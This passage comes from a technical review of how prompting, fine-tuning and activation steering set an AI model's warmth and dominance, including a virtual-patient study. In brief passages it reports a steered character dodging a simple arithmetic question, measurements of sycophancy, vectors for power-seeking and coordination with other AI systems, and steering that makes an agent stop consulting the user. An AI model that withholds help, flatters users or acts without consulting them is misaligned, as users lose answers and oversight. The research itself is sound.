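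They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue, without success. One made the character insert the word "partner" and another made it mention sleep. They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, when a friend asks to meet again soon, the guarded reply is "Maybe next week" with a remark about being busy, while the eager one accepts at once and suggests tomorrow. For every neuron, they averaged the difference in activation between the guarded and eager replies, adjusted it for how strongly the neuron affects its layer's output, and ranked the results. They chose neuron 7515 in layer 9 for further testing.

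The results depended heavily on which replies were compared. In earlier attempts, Chawla and Dhiman compared guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant. The neurons they found this way either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk, presumably because the two kinds of reply differed in more than distance.

The amount added to the neuron follows a simple formula:

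- change in activation = dose × m ÷ |w|

Here w is the vector of fixed weights through which the neuron affects the layer's output, |w| is its length, and m is the typical length of the activations after the layer. With a dose of 0.3, the neuron adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. This is therefore still activation steering, with w as the direction, and it changes many numbers in the later layers.

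In the final test, the model played Sam, a 27-year-old texting a friend. The prompt gave Sam no personality. Three language models from different companies rated how distant each reply was, on a scale from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back or noncommittal), without knowing which condition it came from. Each average covers 27 replies, or 27 per neuron for the random neurons.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
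|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The chosen neuron clearly had a larger effect than the random ones. But by rater B's scores, one random neuron produced a rise nearly half as large, so some of the effect probably comes simply from disturbing the model. In a separate test of several doses, warmth generally fell as distance rose. At a dose of 0.5, distance stopped rising and the replies became vaguer instead of colder. Distance also differs slightly from coldness, because a noncommittal character is both cold and submissive, close to the aloof-introverted region of the circle. Chawla and Dhiman did not measure dominance separately.

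They also switched the character's mood during conversations, using a dose of 0.3 for cool replies and −0.3 for warm ones. The three raters judged that 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 switches went in the planned direction, and that at most two went the other way. With a random neuron on the same schedule, only seven to nine went as planned. Cool replies averaged 3.05 to 3.43 for distance, depending on the rater, and warm ones averaged 1.39 to 1.55. Without steering, the averages were 1.52 to 1.65, so the warm setting mostly returned the character to its usual eagerness. The scale left little room for lower scores.

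The schedule came from outside the model, but a personality state could supply it instead. Each of the five warmth states would select a dose, just as the virtual patient's states select an instruction. The character would then need no new instructions when its mood changed. Its replies would still vary, since even with a constant cool dose, Sam greeted news of a job with "OMG that's insane".

The effect was much weaker without a character. On six ordinary assistant tasks, average warmth fell from 3.28 to 3.06 at a dose of 0.3 and to 2.78 at 0.5, on a five-point scale. The quality of the work fell only slightly, from 4.06 to 3.97 and 3.89 at the same doses. These tasks differ from the chat messages, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to expect this neuron to be a good warmth control for an assistant.

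With the character prompt, steering sometimes kept the user from getting an answer. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character was right in all three trials, and the characters steered with random neurons were right in eight of nine. The character steered with the chosen neuron was right in one of three trials at a dose of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4. In the other three trials it avoided the question, for example by saying "Who cares about math". It never gave a wrong number, which suggests that steering made it less cooperative without impairing its arithmetic. With so few trials, the refusal rate is very uncertain.

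The human check was limited. One recorded reviewer compared pairs of replies and rated many about the same, but judged the steered reply more distant when they noticed a difference. Two colleagues reportedly agreed, though their individual answers are unavailable. Chawla and Dhiman also did not compare the neuron with a full steering vector or with a prompt that simply told Sam to be guarded. The study therefore shows that one neuron can shift how distant this character is, but not whether this method has any advantage.

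*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports human ratings of text steered toward target emotions. The target emotion had a large effect on how much joy people perceived in the text. Steering strength affected how comprehensible they found the text more than how much joy they perceived, which is a reason to ask human readers about both.

### When steering has little effect

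A description in the prompt can cancel a steering vector. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. This gave them trait scores and a written self-description for each character. They then put the descriptions in the prompt, recorded the model's activations, and used linear regression to find the direction in them that best predicted each trait.

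These directions were good for detecting personality. They separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, although those adjectives had not been used to find the directions. To test steering, Frising and Balcells asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted ones, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones. Steering moved the choices from one extreme to the other in jumps, and beyond a strength of 0.4 the output became gibberish. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements whatever the steering strength. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended replies, such as an answer to a dissatisfied customer.

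This seems to conflict with the single-neuron study, where a character prompt made steering more effective, probably because Sam's prompt gave a name and an age but no personality that could counteract the steering. The methods also differed, since Frising and Balcells added their vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Chawla and Dhiman changed their neuron at every token. A developer who wants to steer an assistant should therefore test it with its real system prompt, which may already describe its tone.

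The model's default behaviour also limits steering. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered at several layers and strengths, and a judge model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, and "steerable" if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10.

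Exaggerated styles were the easiest to amplify. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest steering raised hyperbole by 42 points and impoliteness by 41, averaged over the layers. Empathy, patience and gentleness were natural in both models, and steering gpt-oss-20b towards empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being collaborative or goal-oriented, were also natural.

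For warmth, this suggests that a developer can make an ordinary assistant ruder much more easily than kinder. The warm turns in the single-neuron study fit that pattern. Part of the reason is that a trait that already scores 90 cannot gain 40 points. The audit did not systematically test subtracting vectors, so it does not show how easily a developer could remove the default empathy that way.

The closest trait to dominance in the audit was "assertive", defined as confident and decisive with little hedging, which mixes taking the lead with sounding certain. Its scores under steering were among those that varied most between prompts, so an assertiveness vector may work well for one question and poorly for the next. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored its own replies as well as Qwen's, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same size.

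### Training the style into the weights

In a simple version of fine-tuning, a developer takes ordinary conversations, has another language model rewrite the assistant's replies in the intended style, and trains the assistant on the rewritten conversations. For a warm and dominant assistant, the training data would pair the message about quitting a job with the first of the four replies given earlier.

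The rewriting must not change the content, because the model learns from those changes too. If the warm versions tend to omit a piece of advice, as OpenAI's warm example of interview tips did, the trained assistant may also omit advice. The study of warmth training mentioned earlier found that even careful training can have wider effects.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method that starts from about ten first-person statements of a character's traits. A larger "teacher" model uses the statements to answer a set of prompts in character, and the model in training answers the same prompts in its usual manner. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to its usual ones. Next, the trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself.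 A second round of training uses these texts to fill in details the original statements left out.

Maiya and colleagues trained three small models on 11 characters. The "loving" character is gentle and validates feelings, so it is high in warmth. The "remorseful" one is timid and constantly seeks reassurance, which puts it close to the submissive end of the dominance axis. None of the 11 is simply dominant. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and casual versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined, each in its own manner. Maiya and colleagues report that trained characters were harder to break than those created by system prompts or activation steering, and that the training barely changed the models' general abilities.

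### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods on the Big Five personality traits in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B, the only model on which they tested steering. A classifier scored each trait from 0 to 1. Changes in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, are in percentage points.

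| Measure | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in extraversion | +0.91 | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Change in agreeableness | +0.50 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Average change, all five traits | +0.69 | +0.74 | +0.39 |
| MMLU, when raising extraversion | −6 | 0 | −14 |
| MMLU, when raising agreeableness | −7 | −13 | −45 |
| Average MMLU change, all five traits | −7 | −7 | −26 |

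On average, fine-tuning changed the traits slightly more than prompting did, and both lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount. Fine-tuning's advantage was clear on agreeableness, which blends warmth with deference. In the larger Llama-3-8B, the gap on that trait was even wider, at 0.95 for fine-tuning against 0.32 for prompting, and neither method lowered the MMLU score by more than four points for any trait.

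Steering was weaker and did the most damage. Random guessing would still score 25%, so a fall of 45 points probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer. Handa and colleagues chose the steering strength by how well it produced the trait, so a gentler setting might have done less damage. They also ran each test only once, on 350 MMLU questions.

Steering does better in newer comparisons when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts and steering on three models, with targets at three levels of detail. One broad target was to express autonomy instead of dependency, which is related to dominance. A narrower version asked for decisions made by oneself, and the narrowest required the word "self-authored". Scores ranged from 0 to 4 and combined target style, fluency and following the user's request. For broad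 personality targets in Gemma-2-9B, simple difference-of-means steering scored 3.10, the same as a prompt with three examples. For the narrowest targets, steering scored 0.05 and the prompt scored 3.47. A steering vector can make a model sound more independent, but it works poorly for making the model use a particular phrase.

Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for why simple steering often works less well than prompting. They compared activations with and without an instruction and found that the instruction changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas simple steering adds a constant vector with the same strength at every token. They therefore trained steering methods to imitate the effect of a prompt, including one that adjusts its strength for each token and works at every layer.

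They compared the methods on three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. In Llama-3.1-8B, simple steering at one layer scored 30 out of 100, while prompting and the trained method both scored 96. In Qwen2.5-7B, simple steering scored 35, prompting 72 and the trained method 84. A trained version with constant strength did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from training the vectors and using every layer. These results show that steering can be at least as strong as prompting, although these traits are very different from ordinary warmth or dominance.

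The practical differences are clearer than the differences in quality:

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | High for most traits, but lower for agreeableness | High, and harder for later prompts to override | Low to moderate in simple versions, high in trained ones |
| Side effects | Usually small | Vary with the model and training data | Incoherence at high strength, and sometimes a large loss of accuracy |
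| Reversibility | Immediate, by changing the text | Possible if the developer keeps the original weights, but a new style needs more training | Immediate, by changing the strength |
| Access needed | Ability to write instructions | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations while the model runs |

Prompting is the easiest place to start for an assistant whose style should change with every message, and steering is an option if the developer controls the model. Fine-tuning suits a style that should stay the same even when users try to change it. Developers can also combine the methods. When Heyman and Vandeputte added steering to prompts that asked for a particular format, one small model's success rate rose from 73% to 90%, while its coherence score fell from 85 to 82. This might also strengthen a warmth instruction that a model follows only weakly, though tone is much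 harder to check than format.

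## Can warmth and dominance be changed independently?

A developer can give warmth and dominance separate controls, but using one of them may still change both traits in the replies. Independence can mean any of the following:

- In interpersonal theory, the axes are at right angles.
- In a system's controls, each axis has its own setting, and changing one setting leaves the other where it was.
- In the resulting behaviour, readers notice a change in one trait and none in the other.

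Even if warmth and dominance are independent in theory, a developer can easily write a "warmth" instruction that also mentions who should lead. A control that targets only one trait may still change the other, because the model learned its styles from text in which some traits usually occur together.

Pielage and colleagues note that a developer could link their separate state machines for the two axes, or let one score affect both. Even unlinked machines can change state together, because they respond to the same user. A friendly, commanding user makes the virtual patient more likely to become both warm and submissive over the same few messages. An observer could mistake this for a link between the patient's warmth and dominance.

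### Overlaps in the written instructions

The study's instructions for warmth and dominance overlap most clearly in the "low warmth" state. This instruction asks the patient to be polite but cool, but it also suggests phrases such as "I'm unsure" and tells him to leave the initiative to the other person, both of which belong to low dominance. The German original also asks him to sound *zurückhaltend* (reserved), the word the neutral dominance instruction uses as the opposite of dominant.

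Several other instructions overlap too:

| Instruction | Effect on the other axis |
|---|---|
| Very low warmth | Suggests "Just tell me what I should do", which asks the other person to lead |
| Very high warmth | Asks for offers of cooperation or support that nobody requested, which takes the initiative |
| Low dominance | Asks for politeness and willingness to cooperate, which adds warmth |

The instructions for higher warmth also call for more initiative, so a developer who raised only the patient's warmth would probably also get a patient who volunteers more. Warmth varies less across the dominance instructions, since four of the five call for politeness, friendliness or respect.

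As a result, some of the 25 combinations are contradictory. The patient starts the study dominant and uncooperative. If he is in the "very high" state for dominance and the "low" state for warmth, his system prompt contains instructions both to take the lead and to leave the initiative to the other person.

A version of the low-warmth instruction that aims to move only warmth might read:

> In your next message, sound polite but cool. Do not comment on feelings or add personal remarks. Respond to the other person's last point in a matter-of-fact tone. Follow the dominance instruction on how firmly to speak and who takes the lead.

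This leaves out the hedging, the word "reserved" and the remark about initiative. It also drops the original's advice to share information sparingly, which would change the content of the reply. The patient could now be equally cool at both extremes of dominance, saying "I need an appointment this week. Which day can you offer?" when it is very high and "Any day is possible. You decide." when it is very low.

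Developers can check such wording against the adjectives that Agrawal and colleagues attach to the eight regions of the circle. "Insensitive" describes low warmth with moderate dominance, whereas "distant" and "inhibited" describe someone low on both. "Determined" is mainly about dominance, but "outgoing" adds warmth. However, careful wording only removes the overlap from the instructions. A model told to sound cool may still hedge more, so developers have to score its replies on both axes.

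### How many levels, and what counts as neutral?

Five levels per axis may be more than readers can tell apart. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, by Remy Ogasawara and colleagues, describes 1,000 sets of replies, each expressing the same content at five levels from very cold to very warm. A simple statistical model ranked cold replies below warm ones in 95.1% of comparisons. It ranked neighbouring levels correctly in 71.3% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and put all five replies in the right order in 17.9% of the sets. Human readers might do better or worse than the model.

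Three levels per trait would reduce the 25 combinations to nine, few enough for a developer to check one by one. Three levels seem enough for an assistant whose users should notice each change. Five make more sense for a character like the patient, whose manner should change gradually.

"Neutral" is ambiguous for an assistant that is friendly by default. It can mean the midpoint between cold and warm, or the model's usual manner, which is noticeably warmer. In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B scored 4.00 for agreeableness without steering, on a scale from 1 to 5. That leaves little room for steering upwards, as in the audit by Zeng and colleagues.

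Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, found the same asymmetry on a questionnaire based on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. They could lower Llama-3.1-8B's score for "extraverted feeling" from 81.6 to 39.7 out of 100, but could raise it only to 92.4. Jung's categories have little scientific support as a theory of personality, but the scores still show how much room there is to move the model from its default in each direction.

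A "neutral" instruction that asks for a factual tone will therefore make a typical assistant colder than it would be with no instruction. To avoid this, a developer can set the default to the assistant's usual warmth, perhaps +2 on a scale from −5 to 5, and reserve 0 for the midpoint.

### Why adding two steering vectors can move both traits

Two steering vectors can overlap even though they contain no wording. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

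Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers. The warmth vector is (1, 0) and the dominance vector is (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because the warm examples and the dominant examples were both rather energetic. Each vector has a length of 1, so their cosine is (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6. The same calculation gives the distance that any shift covers along each vector:

| Intended change | Shift in the activation | Along warmth | Along dominance |
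|---|---|---|---|
| More warmth | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| More warmth, more dominance | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| More warmth, less dominance | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Steering an assistant towards warmth alone also makes it more dominant. Steering it towards both warmth and dominance overshoots the intended change, while steering it towards warmth and deference produces less than half of the intended change in either trait.

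Orthogonalisation removes the overlap. Its simplest form, Gram–Schmidt, leaves the warmth vector unchanged and subtracts from the dominance vector the part that points along the warmth vector: (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Rescaled to length 1, this is (0, 1). The shift for "more warmth, less dominance" is now (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which gives the full step of warmth.

However, (1, −1) moves the activation only −0.2 along the original dominance vector. If the model's later layers respond to that original direction, the reply will be hardly more deferential. The calculation puts the two new vectors at right angles, but the new dominance vector may no longer control dominance.

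### Separating warmth from sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues tested whether warmth can be changed separately from sycophancy, using the older model Llama 2 7B Chat. Their dataset contained sets of five replies at different levels of warmth, and they built the warmth vector from the very warm and very cold ones. All the replies in a set were meant to agree or disagree with the user to the same extent and to sound equally certain. GPT-6 Astra reviewed 503 sets in which the reply should have contradicted the user, and found no reply at any level of warmth that endorsed the user's belief.

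The scores below are percentages, apparently of two-choice questions on which the model preferred the warm or the sycophantic answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separated vectors | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, with separated vectors and set positions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

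Reducing sycophancy alone cut warmth by more than half. Separating the vectors recovered about two fifths of the warmth lost with ordinary vectors, without increasing sycophancy. The warmth score was then 43.0, so the model still preferred the cold answer more often than the warm one.

Raising warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that raising warmth is safe. The vector barely changed warmth itself, and sycophancy was already too high to rise much.

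Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of their examples contain both warmth and sycophancy, despite their efforts to prevent it. Even after separation, few examples fell in the region of the activations that should correspond to warm but not sycophantic replies. The warm replies were also longer than the cold ones in 79.5% of sets, so the warmth vector probably partly reflects reply length.

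The "set positions" in the last row refer to a method called parameterised steering, which moves every activation to the same position along the vector instead of pushing each one by the same amount. If the target is 3, an activation at 1 moves by 2, and one already at 2.5 moves by 0.5. In the method's basic form, a setting of +1 corresponds to the average warm example, −1 to the average cold one and 0 to the midpoint. This would suit a personality state well, because a stored value such as 0.5 would always stand for the same position.

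Overlapping vectors cause a different problem for this method. If the software sets warmth first and then dominance, the second step moves the activation away from its warmth target. Ogasawara and colleagues therefore split each activation into an amount of each vector and a remainder, change the amounts, and add the parts back together. They prove that the order of the steps then doesn't matter.

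They also tested other strongly correlated traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. Compared with ordinary steering, the combined method roughly doubled the range over which they could steer one trait while holding the other at an extreme. They measured this range from the model's preferences between prepared answers. When GPT-5 mini rated the model's own replies instead, the range was only 15% to 18% wider. A replication on the newer Qwen3-8B gave mixed results and did not include warmth.

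### Training each vector to work alongside the others

Hoppe and colleagues argue that removing the overlap afterwards comes too late. Their vectors act at different layers, so adding the first one changes the activations that reach the second. A vector built from unsteered activations may no longer point in a useful direction by then. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, takes this into account while building the vectors:

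1. Train a simple classifier to distinguish high from low examples of the first trait, using the activations at one layer. The classifier's weights become the first steering vector.
2. Add this vector at various random strengths and record how the activations change at a later layer.
3. Train a classifier for the second trait on a mixture of these shifted activations and unsteered ones. To do well, it has to find a direction that works however strongly the first vector is applied.
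4. Repeat for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

Researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a large rise usually means the writing is becoming incoherent.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
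|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Gram–Schmidt did not help. In a separate comparison at a strength of 1.5, perplexity was above 83 with both Gram–Schmidt and unmodified vectors, but 18.65 with Hoppe and colleagues' method.

This target is close to dominance because, given the two traits' positions on the interpersonal circle, raising extraversion and lowering agreeableness by equal amounts should increase dominance and leave warmth about the same. Here agreeableness fell twice as far as extraversion rose, which suggests that the character became colder as well as more dominant.

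The evidence comes from answers of under 15 words to questionnaire statements, and the results may differ in conversation. The order of training also matters, so a developer who adds a trait later has to retrain any vectors that act after it. With only two axes, this is little extra work.

Reports conflict on whether developers can combine styles trained into a model's weights. Hoppe and colleagues merged three adapters (small sets of extra trained weights), one for each trait they targeted. Extraversion fell by 0.12 when it should have risen, and conscientiousness, which they had not targeted, fell by 1.11. *Persona Cartography*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Big Five adapters can be scaled, inverted and combined by simple arithmetic on their weights in several model families.

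### Separate vectors can still change the same behaviour

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether vectors at right angles produce independent behaviour. They built vectors for the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B and compared them with versions adjusted by five methods to reduce their overlap. The strictest method adjusts all five vectors together until every pair is at right angles. GPT-4o mini then rated the models' answers to interview-style questions on every trait, using a scale from 1 to 5.

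The strict version still left large side effects. In Llama-3-8B, steering agreeableness up rather than down raised agreeableness by 3.67 points, but it also raised extraversion by 2.44 and lowered neuroticism by 3.11. Removing the overlap also made the text less fluent. Gram–Schmidt, which removes overlap from one vector after another, did even worse. It reversed the extraversion vector, so steering "up" lowered extraversion.

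These results allow a rough estimate for warmth and dominance. Because of how the two traits lie on the circle, the sum of the changes in extraversion and agreeableness approximates the change in warmth, and extraversion minus agreeableness approximates the change in dominance. The first two columns of numbers are from Bhandari and colleagues, with strictly separated vectors:

| Model and vector | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Sum (warmth) | Difference (dominance) |
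|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraversion | 3.00 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 2.44 | 3.67 | 6.11 | −1.23 |
| Ministral, extraversion | 3.25 | 3.00 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Ministral, agreeableness | 2.22 | 2.78 | 5.00 | −0.56 |

By this estimate, all four vectors mainly changed warmth. Ministral's extraversion vector hardly affected dominance, although extraversion in people is about half dominance. A developer who used this vector to make an assistant more assertive would mostly make it friendlier.

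Some of the pattern may come from the judge, GPT-4o mini, giving pleasant answers high marks for every desirable trait. That could explain why Llama's agreeableness vector also raised openness and conscientiousness by nearly three points each. But automatic raters can also miss side effects. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, people saw more anger in text steered towards disgust, while an automatic rater's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell.

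Side effects are not always this large. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and carelessness, a correlated trait, by only 15.4. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that, in a speech model, the "angry" vector was almost as close to "surprise" (a cosine of 0.60) as to a second "angry" vector built from other speakers (0.65). Steering towards emotions with such narrow margins missed the target, whereas steering towards sadness, which had a wide margin, did not. A high cosine is therefore good reason to expect spillover, but Bhandari and colleagues' results show that a cosine of zero does not rule it out.

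### Testing dominance against warmth

No published study appears to have steered a model with a dominance vector and a warmth vector and then scored the replies on both axes. The Big Five results are the nearest substitute.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a single "agency" axis behind five differently trained vectors, where agency means acting without consulting the user. The unsteered model asked the user a question in 78% of its tool calls, and steering towards autonomy reduced this to 5%. Vectors for persistence and for attitude to risk affected autonomy more than the traits they were meant to change. An assistant can do all this in a deferential tone, so the result is only weak evidence about conversational dominance. Still, it is worth checking whether a dominance vector makes a tool-using assistant ask permission less often.

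A direct test could start from many sets of four replies like those about quitting a job. Researchers would compute the warmth vector by comparing the two warm replies in each set with the two cold ones, and the dominance vector by comparing the two dominant replies with the two submissive ones. Each side of the warmth comparison would contain equal numbers of dominant and submissive replies, so dominance would largely cancel out. The researchers would then steer each axis up and down at several fixed settings of the other, and have people rate both traits. If raising warmth always lowered dominance by the same amount, a developer could correct for it easily, but a side effect that changed with the setting would be much harder to correct.

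A developer who needs only a few styles could also build one vector for each style, for example by comparing warm and submissive replies with cold and dominant ones. Zai and colleagues extracted such joint vectors for 12 pairs of Jungian traits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors differed from the joint vector by an average of 0.38 times the joint vector's length, compared with 0.77 for sums of unrelated vectors. Adding single-trait vectors therefore captures most, but not all, of a joint style. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the missing part affects the replies.

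## How can one check that the assistant has the intended style?

Instructions, training and steering vectors can all fail to produce the intended style, so a developer has to measure the result. Researchers measure several different things they call "personality", and success on one measure does not guarantee success on another.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
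| The recorded state: the value that the software stores for each axis | Whether the control software follows its rules | Whether the reply has that style |
| The style in the text: features of the wording that a program or trained rater can score | Whether the wording changed, and in which direction | Whether users notice |
| The perceived style: how readers rate the assistant | How the assistant comes across to people like those readers | Which part of the reply gave them that impression |
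| The model's answers to a personality questionnaire | How the model describes itself under a given prompt | How it treats a user |

These checks can disagree about a single reply. Suppose the virtual patient, Herr Schneider, is in the "very high" warmth state and answers an offer with "Friday works. Goodbye." The log shows that he is very warm, but a program that counts friendly words finds none. A reader might find him curt, or just in a hurry. If asked whether it is a warm person, the model will probably say yes, because its system prompt tells it to be cordial.

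*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between the emotion a model reports and the emotion in its writing. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy, then had GPT-4o label the emotion in the model's open-ended texts. They also asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list. With a plain instruction, 75% of the texts showed the intended emotion, and the model picked that emotion every time. With one form of activation steering, 73% of the texts showed the intended emotion, but the model picked it only 1.7% of the time. A developer who checked only the model's choice from the list would have wrongly concluded that this steering had failed.

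### How well can a model score a message?

Any error in the analyser's scores affects both the virtual patient's behaviour and any graph of the conversation.

Pielage and colleagues tested several analysers on 109 German messages from patients and doctors, some of them very short. Three experts with a background in psychology rated the messages on an 11-point scale, and the median rating served as the correct answer. The intraclass correlation between the experts' ratings (where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.60 for dominance and 0.58 for warmth. Even trained people therefore differ noticeably in their ratings, which limits how well any analyser can do.

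The last two rows below are baselines calculated on the assumption that all 11 ratings are equally common.

| Analyser | Dominance: within one point | Dominance: average error | Warmth: within one point | Warmth: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, long prompt | 27% | 2.61 | 73% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1, long prompt | 25% | 2.83 | 69% | 1.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 73% | 1.13 | 42% | 1.98 |
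| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 62% | 1.56 | 23% | 2.81 |
| Random guessing | 26% | 3.64 | 26% | 3.64 |
| Always answering 5 | 27% | 2.73 | 27% | 2.73 |

The figure for guessing is about 26% because, in 31 of the 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of a guess and a correct rating, the two are at most one point apart.

GPT-4.1 mini, which Pielage and colleagues used in their user study, rated warmth reasonably well. Its dominance ratings were within one point of the experts' about as often as random guesses would be. Their average error was smaller than that of random guesses, but hardly smaller than that of always answering 5. If the experts' ratings clustered around the middle, as they may well do for ordinary messages, always answering 5 would have an even smaller error. The task itself doesn't explain this poor result, since the experts agreed on dominance at least as well as on warmth, and Llama's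 ratings were within one point of theirs 73% of the time.

However, GPT-4.1 mini may still be able to detect differences in dominance, because its scores could be off by a constant amount. Suppose the experts rate three messages 2, 4 and 6, and an analyser scores them 5, 7 and 9. None of its scores is within one point of the experts', but it ranks the messages in the same order, and subtracting 3 from each score would make them match. The correlation between the model's scores and the experts' would help show whether this happened, but Pielage and colleagues do not report it.

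Two results hint at an offset. Llama fell from 73% to 52% on dominance with the longer prompt, which mentioned the interpersonal circumplex and gave an example of a 10. Those additions seem unlikely to change what a model can recognise, but they could easily change where it places an ordinary message on the scale. The small Qwen model learned from sentences that GPT-4.1 had written and labelled, yet it scored dominance much better than GPT-4.1 did. Apparently GPT-4.1 could supply useful examples of dominance but did not apply the scale as the experts did.

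Offsets of this kind occur elsewhere. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate 12 fictional students on how likeable and easy to befriend they seemed. The models ranked the students almost identically, with an average correlation of .95, but their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. Their rankings were also similar to those of 198 people, though the models rated attractive profiles more positively and unattractive ones more negatively than people did. A developer who replaced one judge model with another could therefore see an assistant's score shift by a whole point even though the assistant had not changed.

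An offset in the analyser's scores does little harm if a developer only wants to know whether warmth went up or down, but it matters a great deal in a state machine, which acts on the score itself. If the analyser scores ordinary messages as dominant, the patient becomes submissive towards users who have not been dominant.

Agreement within one point can also overstate an analyser's accuracy. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge usually came within one point of the average score from 16 experts on a five-point scale. But the judge and the experts both gave nearly everything high marks, so there was little variation to rank. Anyone testing an analyser should therefore also report the average difference and the correlation.

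### The study with the hostile patient

Pielage and colleagues then had 40 people chat with Herr Schneider, who wanted an appointment and started out dominant and uncooperative. The software initially placed each user in the middle of both axes.

Users were mostly friendly, and the patient's warmth rose from its hostile starting point. Users were somewhat submissive at first, as complementarity predicts towards a dominant patient. Most then stayed near the middle of the dominance scale, and the patient's dominance declined. In conversations of more than 15 turns, repeated conflicts over appointments made some users more dominant. Complementarity predicts that the patient would then become more submissive, but he occasionally returned to his dominant default. In one 50-turn conversation, the user and patient took turns being dominant while their warmth rose and fell together.

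All of these curves show the system's own recorded states. The patient's curve shows which instructions the software selected, and the study includes no independent ratings of the replies that GPT-4.1 wrote from them. The user's curve comes from the analyser, whose dominance scores may be very inaccurate. If it scored every message a few points too low, neutral users would look submissive.

The patient's average dominance would have fallen even without complementarity. If the analyser scored every user message as exactly neutral, the patient's chance of moving from his default to neutral would settle at 25% per reply under the study's weights, and so would his chance of moving back. This again treats each narrow distribution as a single state. Over many conversations, he would spend half his replies in each state, so his average dominance would fall halfway from the default to neutral, and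 his average warmth would rise halfway to neutral. Only movement beyond the halfway point would require users who are actually friendly or dominant.

The same arithmetic explains the reversions. Once a user's manner has been steady for a while, a patient who has moved away from his default has a one-in-four chance of returning to it at each reply, however the user behaves. Pielage and colleagues likewise attribute the reversions to the random transitions.

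The study reports no comparison with a patient whose personality stayed fixed, so it cannot show that changing the patient's state improved the conversations or affected the users. A receptionist who has to apologise for several cancelled appointments will probably sound deferential to any patient. The best evidence of how participants perceived the patient is their informal feedback afterwards, which showed that Herr Schneider had annoyed them as if he were a real person. This suggests that his hostility came across, at least at the start.

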